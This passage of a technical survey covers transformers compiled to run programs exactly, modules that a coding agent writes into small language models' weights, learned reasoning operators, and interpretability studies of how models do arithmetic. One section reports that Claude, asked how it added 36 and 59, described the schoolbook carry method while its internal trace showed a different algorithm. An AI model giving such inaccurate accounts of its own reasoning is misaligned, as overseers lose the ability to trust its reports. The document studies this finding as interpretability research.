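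max(0, t + 1) − max(0, t)

equals 1 for every whole number t from zero upwards and 0 for every negative whole number. It is a switch that turns on at zero.

Three such switches determine each bit of the result. For the bit with place value P, the layer takes each number's remainder after division by 2P and subtracts the second remainder from the first to get D. The bit is 1 if D is from −P to −1 or is at least P. With eight bits, a computer stores −3 as 253, so 5 − (−3) works out as follows.

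| Place value P | Remainder of 5 | Remainder of 253 | D | Bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 5 | 13 | −8 | 1 |
| 16 | 5 | 29 | −24 | 0 |

The three higher bits are also 0, so the answer is 8. Borrowing from one digit to the next takes several steps on paper, but here it happens for all eight bits at once. Turkcan proved the rule for numbers of any fixed length and also checked all 65,536 pairs of 8-bit numbers.

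Turkcan tested the whole machine by writing a conventional interpreter for the same instructions and comparing the two. They gave identical results on every program tested. The test suite has 111 cases: 42 for single instructions, 19 for operations that write to more than one place, and 50 for compiled C programs of up to 1,000 steps. Some of the project's demonstrations are weaker evidence. In its version of Doom with the original map, the enemies run on the conventional interpreter, not the transformer.

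Because the table never grows, Loom's thousandth step takes no longer than its first. Each step is slow, however, taking about 10 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes 24 steps, or roughly a quarter of a second. A program that needs more memory than the table provides cannot run.

| Design | Location of the program | Location of intermediate values | Cost of a step |
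|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr | In the weights | In the hidden states of a single pass | Fixed |
| Percepta | In the input tokens | In a trace that keeps growing | Grows with the logarithm of the trace |
| Loom | In the state table | In the same table, overwritten as needed | Fixed |

Of these three systems, only Tracr puts the user's program into the weights. The weights in Percepta's and Loom's systems contain an interpreter, so an observer has to look at the input to find out what the network is computing. Tzamos mentions compiling individual programs directly into the weights as a further step, and argues that a written trace is more transparent than a call to an outside tool.

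### Inputs outside the limits

Loom's documentation is unusually clear about the limits of its guarantees. An 8-bit signed integer can only range from −128 to 127, so adding 100 and 100 gives −56. That is what an 8-bit computer should return, but someone who wanted the ordinary sum would expect 200.

Loom's FIND instruction searches memory for a value and returns its address, but it works only if the value occurs exactly once. If the value occurs at addresses 2 and 6, attention divides its weight between them and averages the two addresses bit by bit. Loom represents the bit 0 as −1 and the bit 1 as +1, so in three bits address 2 is (−1, +1, −1) and address 6 is (+1, +1, −1). Their average is (0, +1, −1), whose first entry is not a valid bit. A conventional search would return one of the addresses or report an error. Loom's compiler does not check whether values are unique, so the programmer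 has to avoid this case.

### Exact answers from rounded numbers

The proofs behind a compiled program often assume whole numbers, but computers store a neural network's numbers with limited precision. Loom's switch gives 0 when t is −1, but 0.6 when t is −0.4. Its attention heads produce small errors of this kind because their softmax never gives a losing column a weight of exactly zero. The eighth layer therefore resets any stored value within 0.1 of −1 or +1 to exactly that number. As long as each step's error stays inside that margin, errors can't build up over a long program.

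The lookup with keys (2j, −j²) has a different weakness, because its scores grow with the square of the address. A 32-bit floating-point number can represent every whole number up to 16,777,216, which is 4,096². In a lookup of address 4,097, the correct key should score 1 higher than the key for address 4,096. If the computer rounds each product to 32 bits, both keys score exactly 16,785,408, and the head averages the contents of the two addresses. With 64-bit numbers, the same error starts near address 95 million. Tzamos does not state which precision Percepta's interpreter uses.

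Brösamle (2026), in *Latest Exact Match Attention*, instead gives each bit of the address its own coordinate, either −1 or +1, so address 3 in four bits is (−1, −1, +1, +1). The attention head returns the value whose key matches the query in every bit. If several keys match, it returns the latest value, and if none does, it returns zeros. This removes both problems with Percepta's published formula, because no single number has to encode the whole address and a new value replaces an old one. Software can store the keys and values in an ordinary dictionary, so a lookup doesn't slow down as the text gets longer.

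Brösamle proves that such a transformer can simulate a word-RAM, a standard mathematical model of a computer whose memory cells each hold w bits. The proof uses the same kind of floating-point arithmetic as real hardware, and the precision it needs grows only with the logarithm of w. Doubling the word size, for example from 32 to 64 bits, therefore adds a constant number of bits of precision. The number of layers, the width of the hidden states and the number of tokens per instruction all grow in proportion to w, whereas Percepta uses at most five tokens per instruction. The proof doesn't specify the constants, so it doesn't give an actual size for the network.

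Exact matching is also harder to combine with learning. Brösamle trained language models with up to 834 million weights whose attention uses only exact matching. Those with at least 77 million weights predicted text about as well as standard transformers with 55% to 57% as many weights. Brösamle attributes part of the gap to the training method, since around 10% of the largest model's heads never matched anything.

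Programs can also be compiled into transformers with softmax attention, the kind existing language models use. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) presents a compiler that turns Turing machines, a simple mathematical model of a general computer, into softmax transformers. To validate the construction, Brösamle and Eckstein generated 10,000 random pairs of machines and inputs, discarded the 70% to 80% where the machine did not halt or left blanks in its output, and compared the transformer's tokens with the expected sequence for the rest.

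Sah calculated how rounding affects carrying a digit in decimal arithmetic. The compiled circuit compares a value with 9.5, 19.5, 29.5 and so on to decide how many tens to carry, so the carry is correct if the error is below 0.5. With 32-bit numbers, the worst possible error for values up to 81 (9 × 9) is under 0.15, so the carry is always correct. Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with far less precision, where the worst possible error passes 0.5 for values above 28 and reaches 1.43 at 81.

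The worst case does not always occur in practice. On 1,200 problems with six-digit numbers, Sah's circuit was right every time in a Qwen model running in bfloat16 and 99.17% of the time in IBM's Granite (about ten errors). When Sah ran the circuit's own weights in 32-bit precision, the errors disappeared. The same compiled circuit can therefore be exact at one numerical precision and slightly unreliable at another.

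### A faithful copy of a faulty program

Tzamos describes Percepta's guarantee as universal, meaning that if the Sudoku solver is correct, the transformer executes it correctly. This depends on the interpreter's weights being right, the inputs staying within the stated limits and the arithmetic being precise enough. Under those conditions, the network returns the program's answer on every input, including untested ones, which no amount of testing could establish for a trained network.

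But the guarantee covers only the execution of the program, so any mistakes in the program remain. Suppose a programmer writing a Sudoku solver forgets the rule that each digit may appear only once in every three-by-three box. The compiled transformer would execute the solver faithfully and print grids that break this rule. Comparing it with a conventional interpreter, as Turkcan did for Loom, would not reveal the error, because both would run the same faulty instructions. The comparison would also miss a mistake in translating C into those instructions. To find either error, someone has to check the finished grid against the rules of Sudoku.

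## What happens when modules are added to a working language model?

A module inside a working language model, unlike a standalone compiled transformer, has to do its job without changing the model's other abilities. In November 2026, several researchers reported that an AI agent can write such modules directly into a model's weights.

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026), in which GPT-6 Astra edited raw weights, prompted this work. One edit changed 0.016% of the weights in Qwen3.5-0.8B and raised its score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, from 7.9% to 48.1%. The edit uncovered a skill the model already had by fixing a fault that trapped it in reasoning loops. Papailiopoulos's modules instead supply computations that the model lacks.

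### The agent's loop

Papailiopoulos had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, improve a few small open models by repeating five steps:

1. Run the model on a set of problems.
2. Read its failures.
3. Choose failures that share a pattern a small mechanism could fix.
4. Write that mechanism as weights.
5. Attach it to the model and keep it if the score goes up.

The calculator this loop produced raised accuracy on multiplying four- and five-digit numbers from near zero to 100%. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, nine modules raised the score of Qwen3-0.6B-Base from 41% to 55% without further training of the model. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that software can check, such as a minimum length, the same model's score rose from 13% to 35%. The instruction-trained version started at 58% on IFEval and reached 72% with 14 modules, so some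 of the base model's gain may come from abilities that ordinary instruction training would also have taught it.

The calculator, the logic solvers, the rules for following instructions and the modules that track changing facts are exact programs. The vision module also has a small trained part, which lets Qwen2.5-0.5B do arithmetic on handwritten digits. This took about a hundredth as many worked examples as fine-tuning alone.

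Other modules change how the model proceeds instead of supplying an answer. One detects likely mistakes and makes the model reason again, which raised a GSM8K score from 52% to 56%. Another picks the final answer from several attempts. A third is meant to refuse requests about mathematics and catches about 99% of them, so even a module with a simple job can make mistakes.

### How a module stays off

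Rivadeneira Quintero (2026), in *Don't Train It, Write It*, describes a parallel experiment in which Claude Code wrote modules for Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-3-1B. The agent adds attention heads and feed-forward neurons to the existing layers. A gate g multiplies their output m before it joins the hidden state z:

z_new = z + g(z) × m(z).

The gate uses functions such as max(0, s − θ), where s measures how well the hidden state matches a trigger and θ is a threshold. Suppose s is 0.9 on the trigger and never above 0.3 elsewhere. With θ = 0.6, the gate is 0.3 on the trigger and exactly 0 everywhere else. The smooth gates common in neural networks never reach zero. For example, a sigmoid gate with an input of −5 still lets through 0.7% of the module's output.

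One addition module responds to questions of the form "What is a + b? Reply with only the final number." At the token where the model's answer begins, an attention head checks whether "Reply" is at the expected distance. If it is, the rest of the module turns on.

Rivadeneira Quintero combined five modules in Qwen and four in Gemma, then compared each model with its unmodified version on 1,023,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. The next-token probabilities were identical throughout. But both versions ran at 32-bit precision, whereas the released models use 16-bit. Changing the precision alone altered Qwen's most likely next token at about 2.4% of positions, so the match holds only when both versions run at the same precision.

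The gate also does not protect against a badly chosen trigger. Of 45 finished modules, four had measurable side effects. The worst changed the most likely token at 44 of every 10,000 positions. During development, one module's gate opened at every line break and disrupted a second module.

### Fitting a module to its host

A calculator uses the same algorithm in every model, but models represent its inputs differently, so the agent has to fit the module's input and output connections to each model. To read digits, it can average the hidden states of tokens that contain each digit and build a reader from the differences between the averages. This requires labels for the digits but not the answers to any sums. To output a result, the module raises the score of the token for the correct next digit.

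In the addition module, the first heads measure how long the numbers are. Later heads use that length to fetch the two digits for the current column. The model writes its answer from left to right, so the module also has to work out whether a carry will arrive from the right. A column whose digits sum to 10 or more always produces a carry, and a column whose digits sum to 9 produces one only if it receives one.

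The modules look ahead over a limited number of columns. In 444,445 + 555,555, the last column produces a carry that travels through five columns whose digits each sum to 9, giving 1,000,000. A module can fail on runs of five to eight such columns, depending on which agent session wrote it. All ten addition modules still scored 100% on a test of 3,000 random problems with up to 30 digits, but such a test can miss this flaw. Two random digits sum to 9 one time in ten, so a test of this size has only about a one-in-four chance of containing even one run of five.

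The wiring also determines whether a module can move to another model. Papailiopoulos transferred modules from Qwen3-0.6B to Qwen3-1.7B and to some models from other families, including SmolLM2 and Granite, after refitting the modules' inputs and outputs. The same modules helped Qwen3-4B only a little.

Changing the hardware can also affect whether a module works. All five of Rivadeneira Quintero's Qwen multiplication modules solved one example on the intended hardware, but on a laptop's graphics chip, three of them had no effect on that example and the model gave its original wrong answer.

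### Tests the agent never saw

Papailiopoulos's agent reads a model's failures and keeps the modules that raise the model's score, so a module could become suited to the wording of one benchmark. To guard against this, Rivadeneira Quintero finalized the test problems before the agent started and never showed them to it. The agent could run the model up to 50 times per session, with up to 512 prompts per run. It could also request the model's overall accuracy on a separate validation set.

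For multiplication, the agent could run the model only on numbers of up to six digits. All ten modules, five for each model, were still perfect on numbers of 13 to 20 digits. Models fine-tuned with LoRA on as many examples as the agent's budget allowed got at most 0.5% of these longer problems right. The agent's manual described designs from earlier sessions, so the agent did not have to invent the method. For two other tasks, following directions and evaluating logical expressions, the manual specified only what to compute, and the agent designed the circuits itself.

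The five combined modules raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on BIG-Bench Hard from 20 to 41, above the 35 scored by the 7-billion-weight version. Random guessing scores zero on this scale, so these scores are not comparable with Papailiopoulos's percentages. The entire gain came from 6 of the 24 tasks. The modules changed nothing on the other 18 tasks or on almost 16,000 questions from five other benchmarks.

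One BIG-Bench Hard task gives a chain of statements such as "Ann says Bob lies" and asks whether the last person tells the truth. The module counts the words that mean lying and answers yes if the count is even. This shortcut is valid for the fixed format, but labeling the module "reasons about honesty" would badly overstate what it does. Most of the BIG-Bench Hard modules kept perfect scores on reworded questions whose type was announced in advance. The worst module, which tracks objects that people swap, fell to 76.8% on the hardest version of its task.

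The benefit may be smaller outside such formats. Even a perfect external calculator for addition and subtraction raised Qwen's score on GSM-HARD, a set of word problems with large numbers, only from 23.5% to 28.25%. Most of its errors evidently had other causes, such as setting up the wrong calculation. This may be why Papailiopoulos's modules for GSM8K do more than arithmetic.

Combining several modules in one model can also fail. In Gemma, no multiplication module worked alongside the object-tracking modules. Either the multiplication module no longer produced its own answers or the tracking answers changed. The agent also ran out of time in 5 of 50 sessions without producing a module.

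### Reinforcement learning with modules attached

Papailiopoulos then used reinforcement learning to train models with the modules in place. On BIG-Bench Hard, reinforcement learning alone took Qwen3-0.6B to 54%, about the same as attaching modules without training, and the combination reached 60%. On IFEval, reinforcement learning alone reached 46%, well above the 35% from modules alone, and adding modules raised that by only two points.

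The largest difference was on GSM8K, where the model scored 68% after reinforcement learning without modules and 80% with them. But attaching eight modules after ordinary reinforcement learning gave 83%, so the model did not need to train with modules to benefit from them on this benchmark.

Some of the modules were broken or only half working. Papailiopoulos found that the model learned during training where a half-broken module was still useful, when to switch off a broken or useless one, and when to drop one for a better one. This makes a system more tolerant of a bad module. It also means that an engineer can no longer tell from a list of the attached modules which ones the model relies on.

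Training the written weights themselves is riskier. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) describes game-playing networks that language models wrote from a game's rules. A single update with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, removed most of one network's success. In Papailiopoulos's account, by contrast, the model mainly learned when and how to use the modules.

Another compromise is to freeze the module and train the parts that connect it to the language model. Rivadeneira Quintero cites a system by Granitzer and colleagues that solved all 750 object-tracking problems in BIG-Bench Hard with Gemma-3-1B. Granitzer and colleagues froze the system's central memory module and trained the parts that write to it, read from it and switch it on.

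### A processor and a story writer inside Qwen

Agrawal's Qwenputer adds a whole processor to a model rather than a module for one task. Its successor, QwenPU, adds a vector unit, which lets the processor work on a list of numbers at once. With this unit, QwenPU can run stories260K, a story-writing language model with 260,000 weights, as a C program inside Qwen3.5-4B.

The processor can run any network that fits in its memory, but it is extremely slow. Chawla and Dhiman estimate that it completes about six of stories260K's weight operations per token Qwen processes. LM2, which compiles its story network directly, completes about 1.26 million per token.

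To compile a story network directly, Chawla and Dhiman had to work within Qwen's 16-bit number format, which represents every whole number up to 256 exactly but rounds 257 to 256. They therefore trained a network whose hidden neurons output only 0 or 1, depending on whether a sum of small whole numbers reaches a threshold. The compiler implements each threshold with the same kind of switch that Loom uses. The finished network reads the last 16 characters and eight memory tables, which record what followed similar passages earlier in the story.

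These restrictions make the network worse at predicting text. On unseen stories, the restricted network gave the correct next character a typical probability of about 45%, compared with 54% for stories260K. One of the restricted network's stories about a dog includes the sentence "He wanted to find a new toy in his mouth."

The compiled layers produced the same characters as the original whole-number story network in every test, including runs of 300 characters, so an engineer can verify exactly that they are a faithful copy. The match doesn't explain why the network chooses one character over another, because Chawla and Dhiman compiled a trained network whose 5.7 million learned weights remain as hard to interpret as before.

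LM2 also slightly changes the model it is added to. The Qwen3.5-0.8B version places 40 compiled layers before Qwen's own 24 and widens each hidden state from 1,024 numbers to 5,632. It takes up 18.1 gigabytes, whereas 0.8 billion weights at 16 bits would need only about 1.6. The next 32 tokens matched the original model's for 15 of 16 test prompts, but for only 11 in the larger 4B version.

For each message, LM2's outside program prompts Qwen to answer whether the user wants a story and compares the scores for "yes" and "no". If "yes" scores higher, the program starts a tool call and has Qwen write the first sentence. It then runs the compiled layers character by character, skipping Qwen's original layers to save time. The fastest version of QwenPU also uses a dedicated program that runs only the compiled layers.

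This outside program chose correctly for 56 of 60 messages. It wrongly sent the other four to the story writer, including one about the history of the Eiffel Tower. An observer can log these decisions as easily as calls to an external tool. The story calculations happen inside the model, but the program that controls them is outside it, like the orchestrator in extrinsic tool use.

### Operators with learned jobs

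In all these systems, someone specifies a module's task before the module exists. *TYLER* (Lin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) instead names three broad kinds of reasoning and lets training determine what the corresponding operators do. Tyler's global orientation operator is meant for planning, its state update operator for tracking intermediate results, and its procedural abstraction operator for reusable solution methods.

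Each operator has its own special token, which the model can choose as its next output instead of an ordinary word. When the model chooses one, the software hides the token, adds a set of learned query vectors to the text so far, and passes everything through a version of the model with small trained additions. A layer specific to the operator then turns the resulting hidden states into new vectors in the model's context, eight for global orientation and four for each of the other operators. The model continues writing, and its attention heads can use these vectors, but the user cannot see them.

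Training has two stages. In the first, the model is frozen and the operators learn from 15,000 written solutions to mathematics problems. Simple formatting rules determine where each operator goes: global orientation at the start of an answer, state update after a blank line or a numbered step, and procedural abstraction before a formula or a block of code. The only training signal is whether the added vectors make the solution's text easier to predict, so the operators are not directly rewarded for planning or keeping track of results.

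The second stage freezes the operators and uses reinforcement learning to teach the model when to call them. The reward for a correct solution drops by 0.1 for every call beyond the fifth, so a solution with seven calls would earn 0.8 if a correct answer is worth 1. Another term gives extra weight to the choice of operator, because a solution contains many ordinary tokens and only a few calls.

The table shows average accuracy on four benchmarks with Qwen3-4B.

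| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning in text | 56.6% |
| Full Tyler system | 65.8% |
| Operators at every eligible point, without learned choices | 63.4% |
| One shared operator in place of three | 63.0% |
| State update and global orientation swapped | 60.4% |

Much of the overall gain came from GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, where accuracy rose from 16% to 43%. The average gain on the other three benchmarks was about three points. The 16% baseline on GPQA-Diamond is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. This may be partly because some answers ran past the token limit or lacked the required format.

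In the last two rows of the table, sharing one operator lowered accuracy by nearly three points and swapping two lowered it by more than five, so the operators are not interchangeable. But this does not establish that global orientation does any planning. It was trained to work at the start of an answer, and state update was trained to work between steps. Swapping them puts each in an unfamiliar position, which could lower accuracy whatever they compute.

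Lin and colleagues also removed the operators one at a time and classified the new errors on MATH-500. Without global orientation, the model made more mistakes in choosing a strategy and setting up the problem. Removing state update led to more errors in arithmetic and intermediate results, and removing procedural abstraction led to more procedural and symbolic errors. This is better evidence that the names fit, because each removal increased the type of error the operator's name suggests. But an operator's position in the answer could still explain the pattern, since setting up a problem usually happens at the beginning, where global orientation operates.

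"Typed" also means less in Tyler than in Shaska's design. Tyler's operators all read the same context and return the same kind of vector, so no declared type restricts what they receive or produce. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the operators' roles are "learned rather than guaranteed by construction" and recommend logging which operator the model calls and where. Such a log would record, for example, that the model called "state update" after the third step, but not what state it updated.

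### Taking the tool away

Researchers can also try to move a skill into a model's ordinary weights by letting the model practise with a tool and then removing the tool. They tried this with Qwen2.5-0.5B on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines several numbers to make a target. For example, 3, 5 and 7 can make 22 as 3 × 5 + 7.

A model that always had a calculator during reinforcement learning came to rely on it, solving 54% of the test puzzles with the calculator but only 3.6% without it. In about two-thirds of its attempts without the calculator, it still wrote calculator requests.

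Another model lost the calculator gradually. At training step t, the probability that it was available was

max(0, 1 − t / 67),

so the model had it about half the time at step 33 and never in the last third of the 100 steps. This model solved 36.8% of the puzzles without a calculator and made no requests for the missing tool.

Gradual removal clearly prevented dependence, but it is less clear that the calculator helped the model learn arithmetic. A third model, which never had a calculator during reinforcement learning, also solved 36.8%. With eight attempts per puzzle, the gradual-removal model scored 65.0% to the third model's 60.2%, but that difference is well within the margin of error for a test of only 50 puzzles. All three models had first learned to write calculator requests from examples. A model that skipped this step and never trained with a calculator did best on the first attempt,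 at 55.3%.

Any arithmetic the gradually weaned model learned is now spread through its ordinary weights. The model has no gate to log, no program to compare with a specification and no operator token marking the start of a calculation. A researcher who wanted to know how it adds two numbers would first have to locate the mechanism, as Feucht, Haklay and colleagues did for the addition neurons in Llama.

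## Do ordinary language models already contain symbolic operations?

Language models learn some arithmetic just by predicting text, without an attached calculator or a processor compiled into their weights. If this training already produces discrete operations, engineers might be able to find and reuse them instead of building new ones.

### Two routes to 36 + 59

In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model adds 36 and 59. They found two groups of features working in parallel, where a feature is a pattern of activity that responds to one recognisable property, such as a number ending in 9.

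To add 36 and 59, one group of features estimated the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 led to a feature for sums near 92. Another group found the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95. Numbers with the same last digit are 10 apart, so the estimate can be off by as much as 4 and still give the right answer.

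The last-digit step works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and the model uses the same entry in text that does not look like a sum. For example, the feature for 6 and 9 is active when Claude predicts the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The entry is therefore reusable and has a predictable effect, like a symbolic operation.

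When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. But the trace for that conversation contained the same features as before, so Claude had described the wrong algorithm. According to the researchers, Claude learned to describe arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do arithmetic through a separate process.

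The traces are also indirect, because the method described in *Circuit Tracing* analyses a "replacement model" in which more interpretable components approximate the feed-forward layers. Experiments such as the one with the citation are therefore important, since they test whether a feature matters to the prediction. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* applied the method to a GPT-2 mechanism for comparing numbers and found some differences from earlier reports, so the description of a mechanism may depend partly on the tool.

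### Numbers on circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of them right. In all three, a linear map could approximate a number's hidden state from nine quantities: the number a itself, and

cos(2πa / T) and sin(2πa / T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

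Each pair gives a number's position on a circle that the numbers go round once every T steps. On the circle with T = 10, the position depends only on the last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole arrangement a helix because the numbers go round the circles as they increase.

On a circle, adding numbers means adding angles. With T = 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so the number 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. They add up to 540 degrees, or 180 after removing a full turn, which is the position of 5. With T = 100, each unit is 3.6 degrees, and the two angles add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95. The second circle gives the full answer in principle, but an error of a few degrees would change it. The first circle determines the last digit with ten times the margin for error. This resembles how Claude, a different model, combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit.

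To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a model on one sum, replaced the first number's hidden state with the helix for a different number, and measured how much the score of the new correct answer rose. In GPT-J, the helix raised it by up to 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the real hidden state and 3.1 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. The helix therefore contains most of the information the model uses for addition. For whole-number division and multiplication by 1.5, the helix preserved less of the effect than nine directions chosen only to capture as much variation in the hidden states as possible.

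In GPT-J, attention heads bring the two helices to the last token, feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the middle step uses an identity from trigonometry,

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y,

but they could not isolate this calculation in the network. Their account therefore describes the inputs and outputs of the addition much better than the addition itself.

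### A clock or a bag of rules?

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, as well as two Llama 3 models, and reached a different conclusion. They argue that the models combine many simple rules, a "bag of heuristics", rather than following a general algorithm or memorising every answer. For example, when Llama 3 8B calculates 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns. Each raises the score of 158 a little, and together they give it the highest score.

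About 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to preserve most of Llama's performance. An automatic procedure matched 91% of these neurons to a recognisable rule. A match required an overlap of only 60% between the problems that activated the neuron and the problems that the rule covered, so a label such as "results from 150 to 180" may be only roughly right.

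The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that reads the circle with period T = 10 will seem to follow a rule about last digits, and one that reads the circle with T = 2 will seem to follow a rule about odd and even numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark found these periods in GPT-J's most important neurons. When they replaced the neurons' inputs with values from a fitted formula, the model kept about 75% of its performance.

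Researchers still disagree about whether the network calculates a single value for the sum, which later neurons then read. The clock account requires such a value, whereas independent rules could each contribute directly to the answer without one. In GPT-J, inserting the helix for the sum at the last token has a strong effect, which is good evidence for a shared value. The effect is weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the clock may be only one of several methods. Feucht and colleagues later found that Llama 3.1 8B reaches 14 before converting it to February, which supports a shared value in that model as well. But *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified understanding of how language models do arithmetic as an open problem.

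The algorithm can be much tidier in a network that learns only arithmetic. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes a transformer trained on integer addition whose algorithm the researchers fully verified. They then inserted it into a larger untrained model and trained the combined model to subtract as well as add. The combined model reused much of the addition mechanism.

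### Replacing hidden states with an equation

Work from 2026 finds more orderly structure in how language models store a problem. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether an equation built from symbols could replace a network's hidden states. The equation is

E = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b,

where fᵢ is the vector for a symbol, such as the number 3, and rᵢ is the vector for its role, such as "first number". The operation ⊗ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other and puts the results in a table. W and b turn the sum of these tables into a hidden state.

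Suppose that 3 has the vector (2, 1) and 7 has the vector (0, 3), while the roles "first" and "second" have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Then 3 − 7 and 7 − 3 give different tables:

```
3 − 7:   2 0      7 − 3:   0 2
         1 3               3 1
```

Simply adding the vectors for 3 and 7 would give the same result for both. The vector codes in Dhanraj and Eliasmith's system are a special case of this scheme. The system's designers chose the scheme, whereas McCoy and colleagues looked for it in networks that were free to learn a different one.

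They fitted the equation to a network's hidden states, replaced those states with the equation's output and checked whether the network still gave the right answers. In small networks trained to reverse lists of letters, the best version of the equation worked on at least 99.98% of new lists. They also tested GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on arithmetic, syllogisms, short Python programs and three ways of rewriting sentences, replacing the hidden states for the variable part of each problem at all 25 layers. The largest drop in average accuracy was 2.36 percentage points, on arithmetic.

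The researchers also used the equation to edit problems inside the model. In −2 + 3 × −4, they subtracted the contribution of the 3 and added that of an 8, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this kind worked 97.8% of the time, and the average success rate across 31 kinds of edit was 90.3%.

But the equation replaces only the representation of the problem. It adds up a separate contribution from each symbol, much like the linear maps that could not compute XOR, so GPT-OSS's weights still have to multiply 3 by −4. McCoy and colleagues do not claim to explain how the network does this multiplication or how it produces its hidden states.

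The evidence is also weakest for arithmetic. To check whether a network combines symbols with roles, the researchers fitted the equation without some combinations and then tested it on those. When problems contained several new combinations, the equation did much better than a strict chance baseline on the other five tasks, but not on arithmetic. GPT-OSS may therefore store "3 as the first number" as a single unit, unrelated to "3 as the second number". It would not need many such units, because the numbers only range from −9 to 9.

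McCoy and colleagues conclude that the networks are only approximately symbolic. In one test, they trained a separate decoder to reconstruct complex sentences from the hidden state of the full stop. For GPT-OSS's middle layer, the decoder succeeded 71% of the time with the real hidden states and 96% with the versions the equation produced, although it had trained only on the real ones. They take this as a sign that the network contains a noisy version of the pattern and that the equation removes the noise.

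### Linking operations from different tasks

*Latent Assembly* (Chen, Zhang and Feng, 2026) looked for the operations themselves. It first tested its method on transformers compiled with Tracr, where the true operations are known. The method correctly classified all 66 pairs of steps as performing the same operation or different ones. Comparing the attention heads involved gave the right answer for only 33 pairs, so the location of a step is a poor guide to what it does.

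Chen and colleagues then gave Qwen2.5-14B, Gemma-4-12B and Llama-3.1-8B small tables of records about people. They found two operations, which they named SELECT and LOAD. SELECT picks a record and LOAD retrieves one of its fields. In one experiment, a first prompt asked for Alice's job, and a second, with a different table, asked for Bob's city. They copied SELECT's output from the first run into the second. Qwen and Gemma then returned Alice's city from the second table in every case, and Llama did so in 83% of cases. The copied value therefore worked as a pointer to a record and did not contain the answer.

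Chen and colleagues also found LOAD, ADD and COMPARE in three separate tasks and linked them to solve a new task, which was to look up a sensor reading, add a correction and compare the result with an alert threshold. Each link uses one map that reads an operation's result and another that writes it into the next operation's input. They fitted these maps only on the original tasks. Copying the raw hidden states without the maps did not work for any link.

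| Method | Qwen, unequal values | Qwen, equal values | Qwen, all | Gemma, unequal values | Gemma, equal values | Gemma, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked operations | 100% | 42% | 81% | 72% | 100% | 81% |
| COMPARE given its correct internal state | 100% | 70% | 90% | 70% | 100% | 80% |
| Model answers immediately | 49% | 2% | 33% | 39% | 18% | 32% |
| Intermediate results passed as text | 100% | 100% | 100% | 71% | 100% | 81% |

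Qwen's chain scores 81% overall against a reference of 90%, and all its errors are on problems where the corrected reading equals the threshold. This pattern suggests that the links pass on approximate numbers, because a slightly wrong value usually stays on the correct side of a threshold but no longer equals it. Gemma has the opposite weakness even when the results are passed as text, so its difficulty seems to lie in the comparison rather than the links.

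The chain depends on its first step. When the researchers redirected LOAD to a different sensor station, Qwen's answer changed to match that station 99% of the time. Longer chains were less reliable. With ten operations, accuracy on unequal values was 85%, compared with over 99% when the results were passed as text. Given an exact input, a single step returned the exact value only 86% to 94% of the time.

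The model needs a surrounding program to start each operation in this chain and put the numbers in place, although Qwen can write the plan and did so correctly for all 400 questions in one test. There is better evidence that the models use the individual operations' inputs in normal processing. Chen and colleagues took pairs of prompts with different answers and swapped only the small part of the hidden state that their method had identified. In Qwen and Gemma, the answer switched 89% to 99% of the time. Swapping the rest of the hidden state switched it at most 0.6% of the time.

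### From trained weights back to programs

A compiler such as Tracr turns a RASP program into weights. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) did the reverse in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, turning small GPT-2-style transformers trained in the usual way into RASP programs.

The first step rewrites the whole network as a program, with a separate variable for every path through the layers. This program is exact if a linear map can replace the network's normalisation, but it can be very long. For a four-layer model that finds the most frequent letter in a string, it had 16,201,616 lines. The second step removes everything that has little effect on the predictions, which left three lines. Those lines give every letter equal attention, which yields the proportion of each letter, and then output the letter with the largest proportion.

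The program for sorting numbers is almost as simple. Given 10, 15, 4 and 9, the model has to write 4, 9, 10, 15. After each number, attention gives the most weight to the next larger number in the list. A second operation turns this weighting into a definite choice. Huang and colleagues had no ready-made instruction for the second operation, so they worked out what it does by examining sample inputs.

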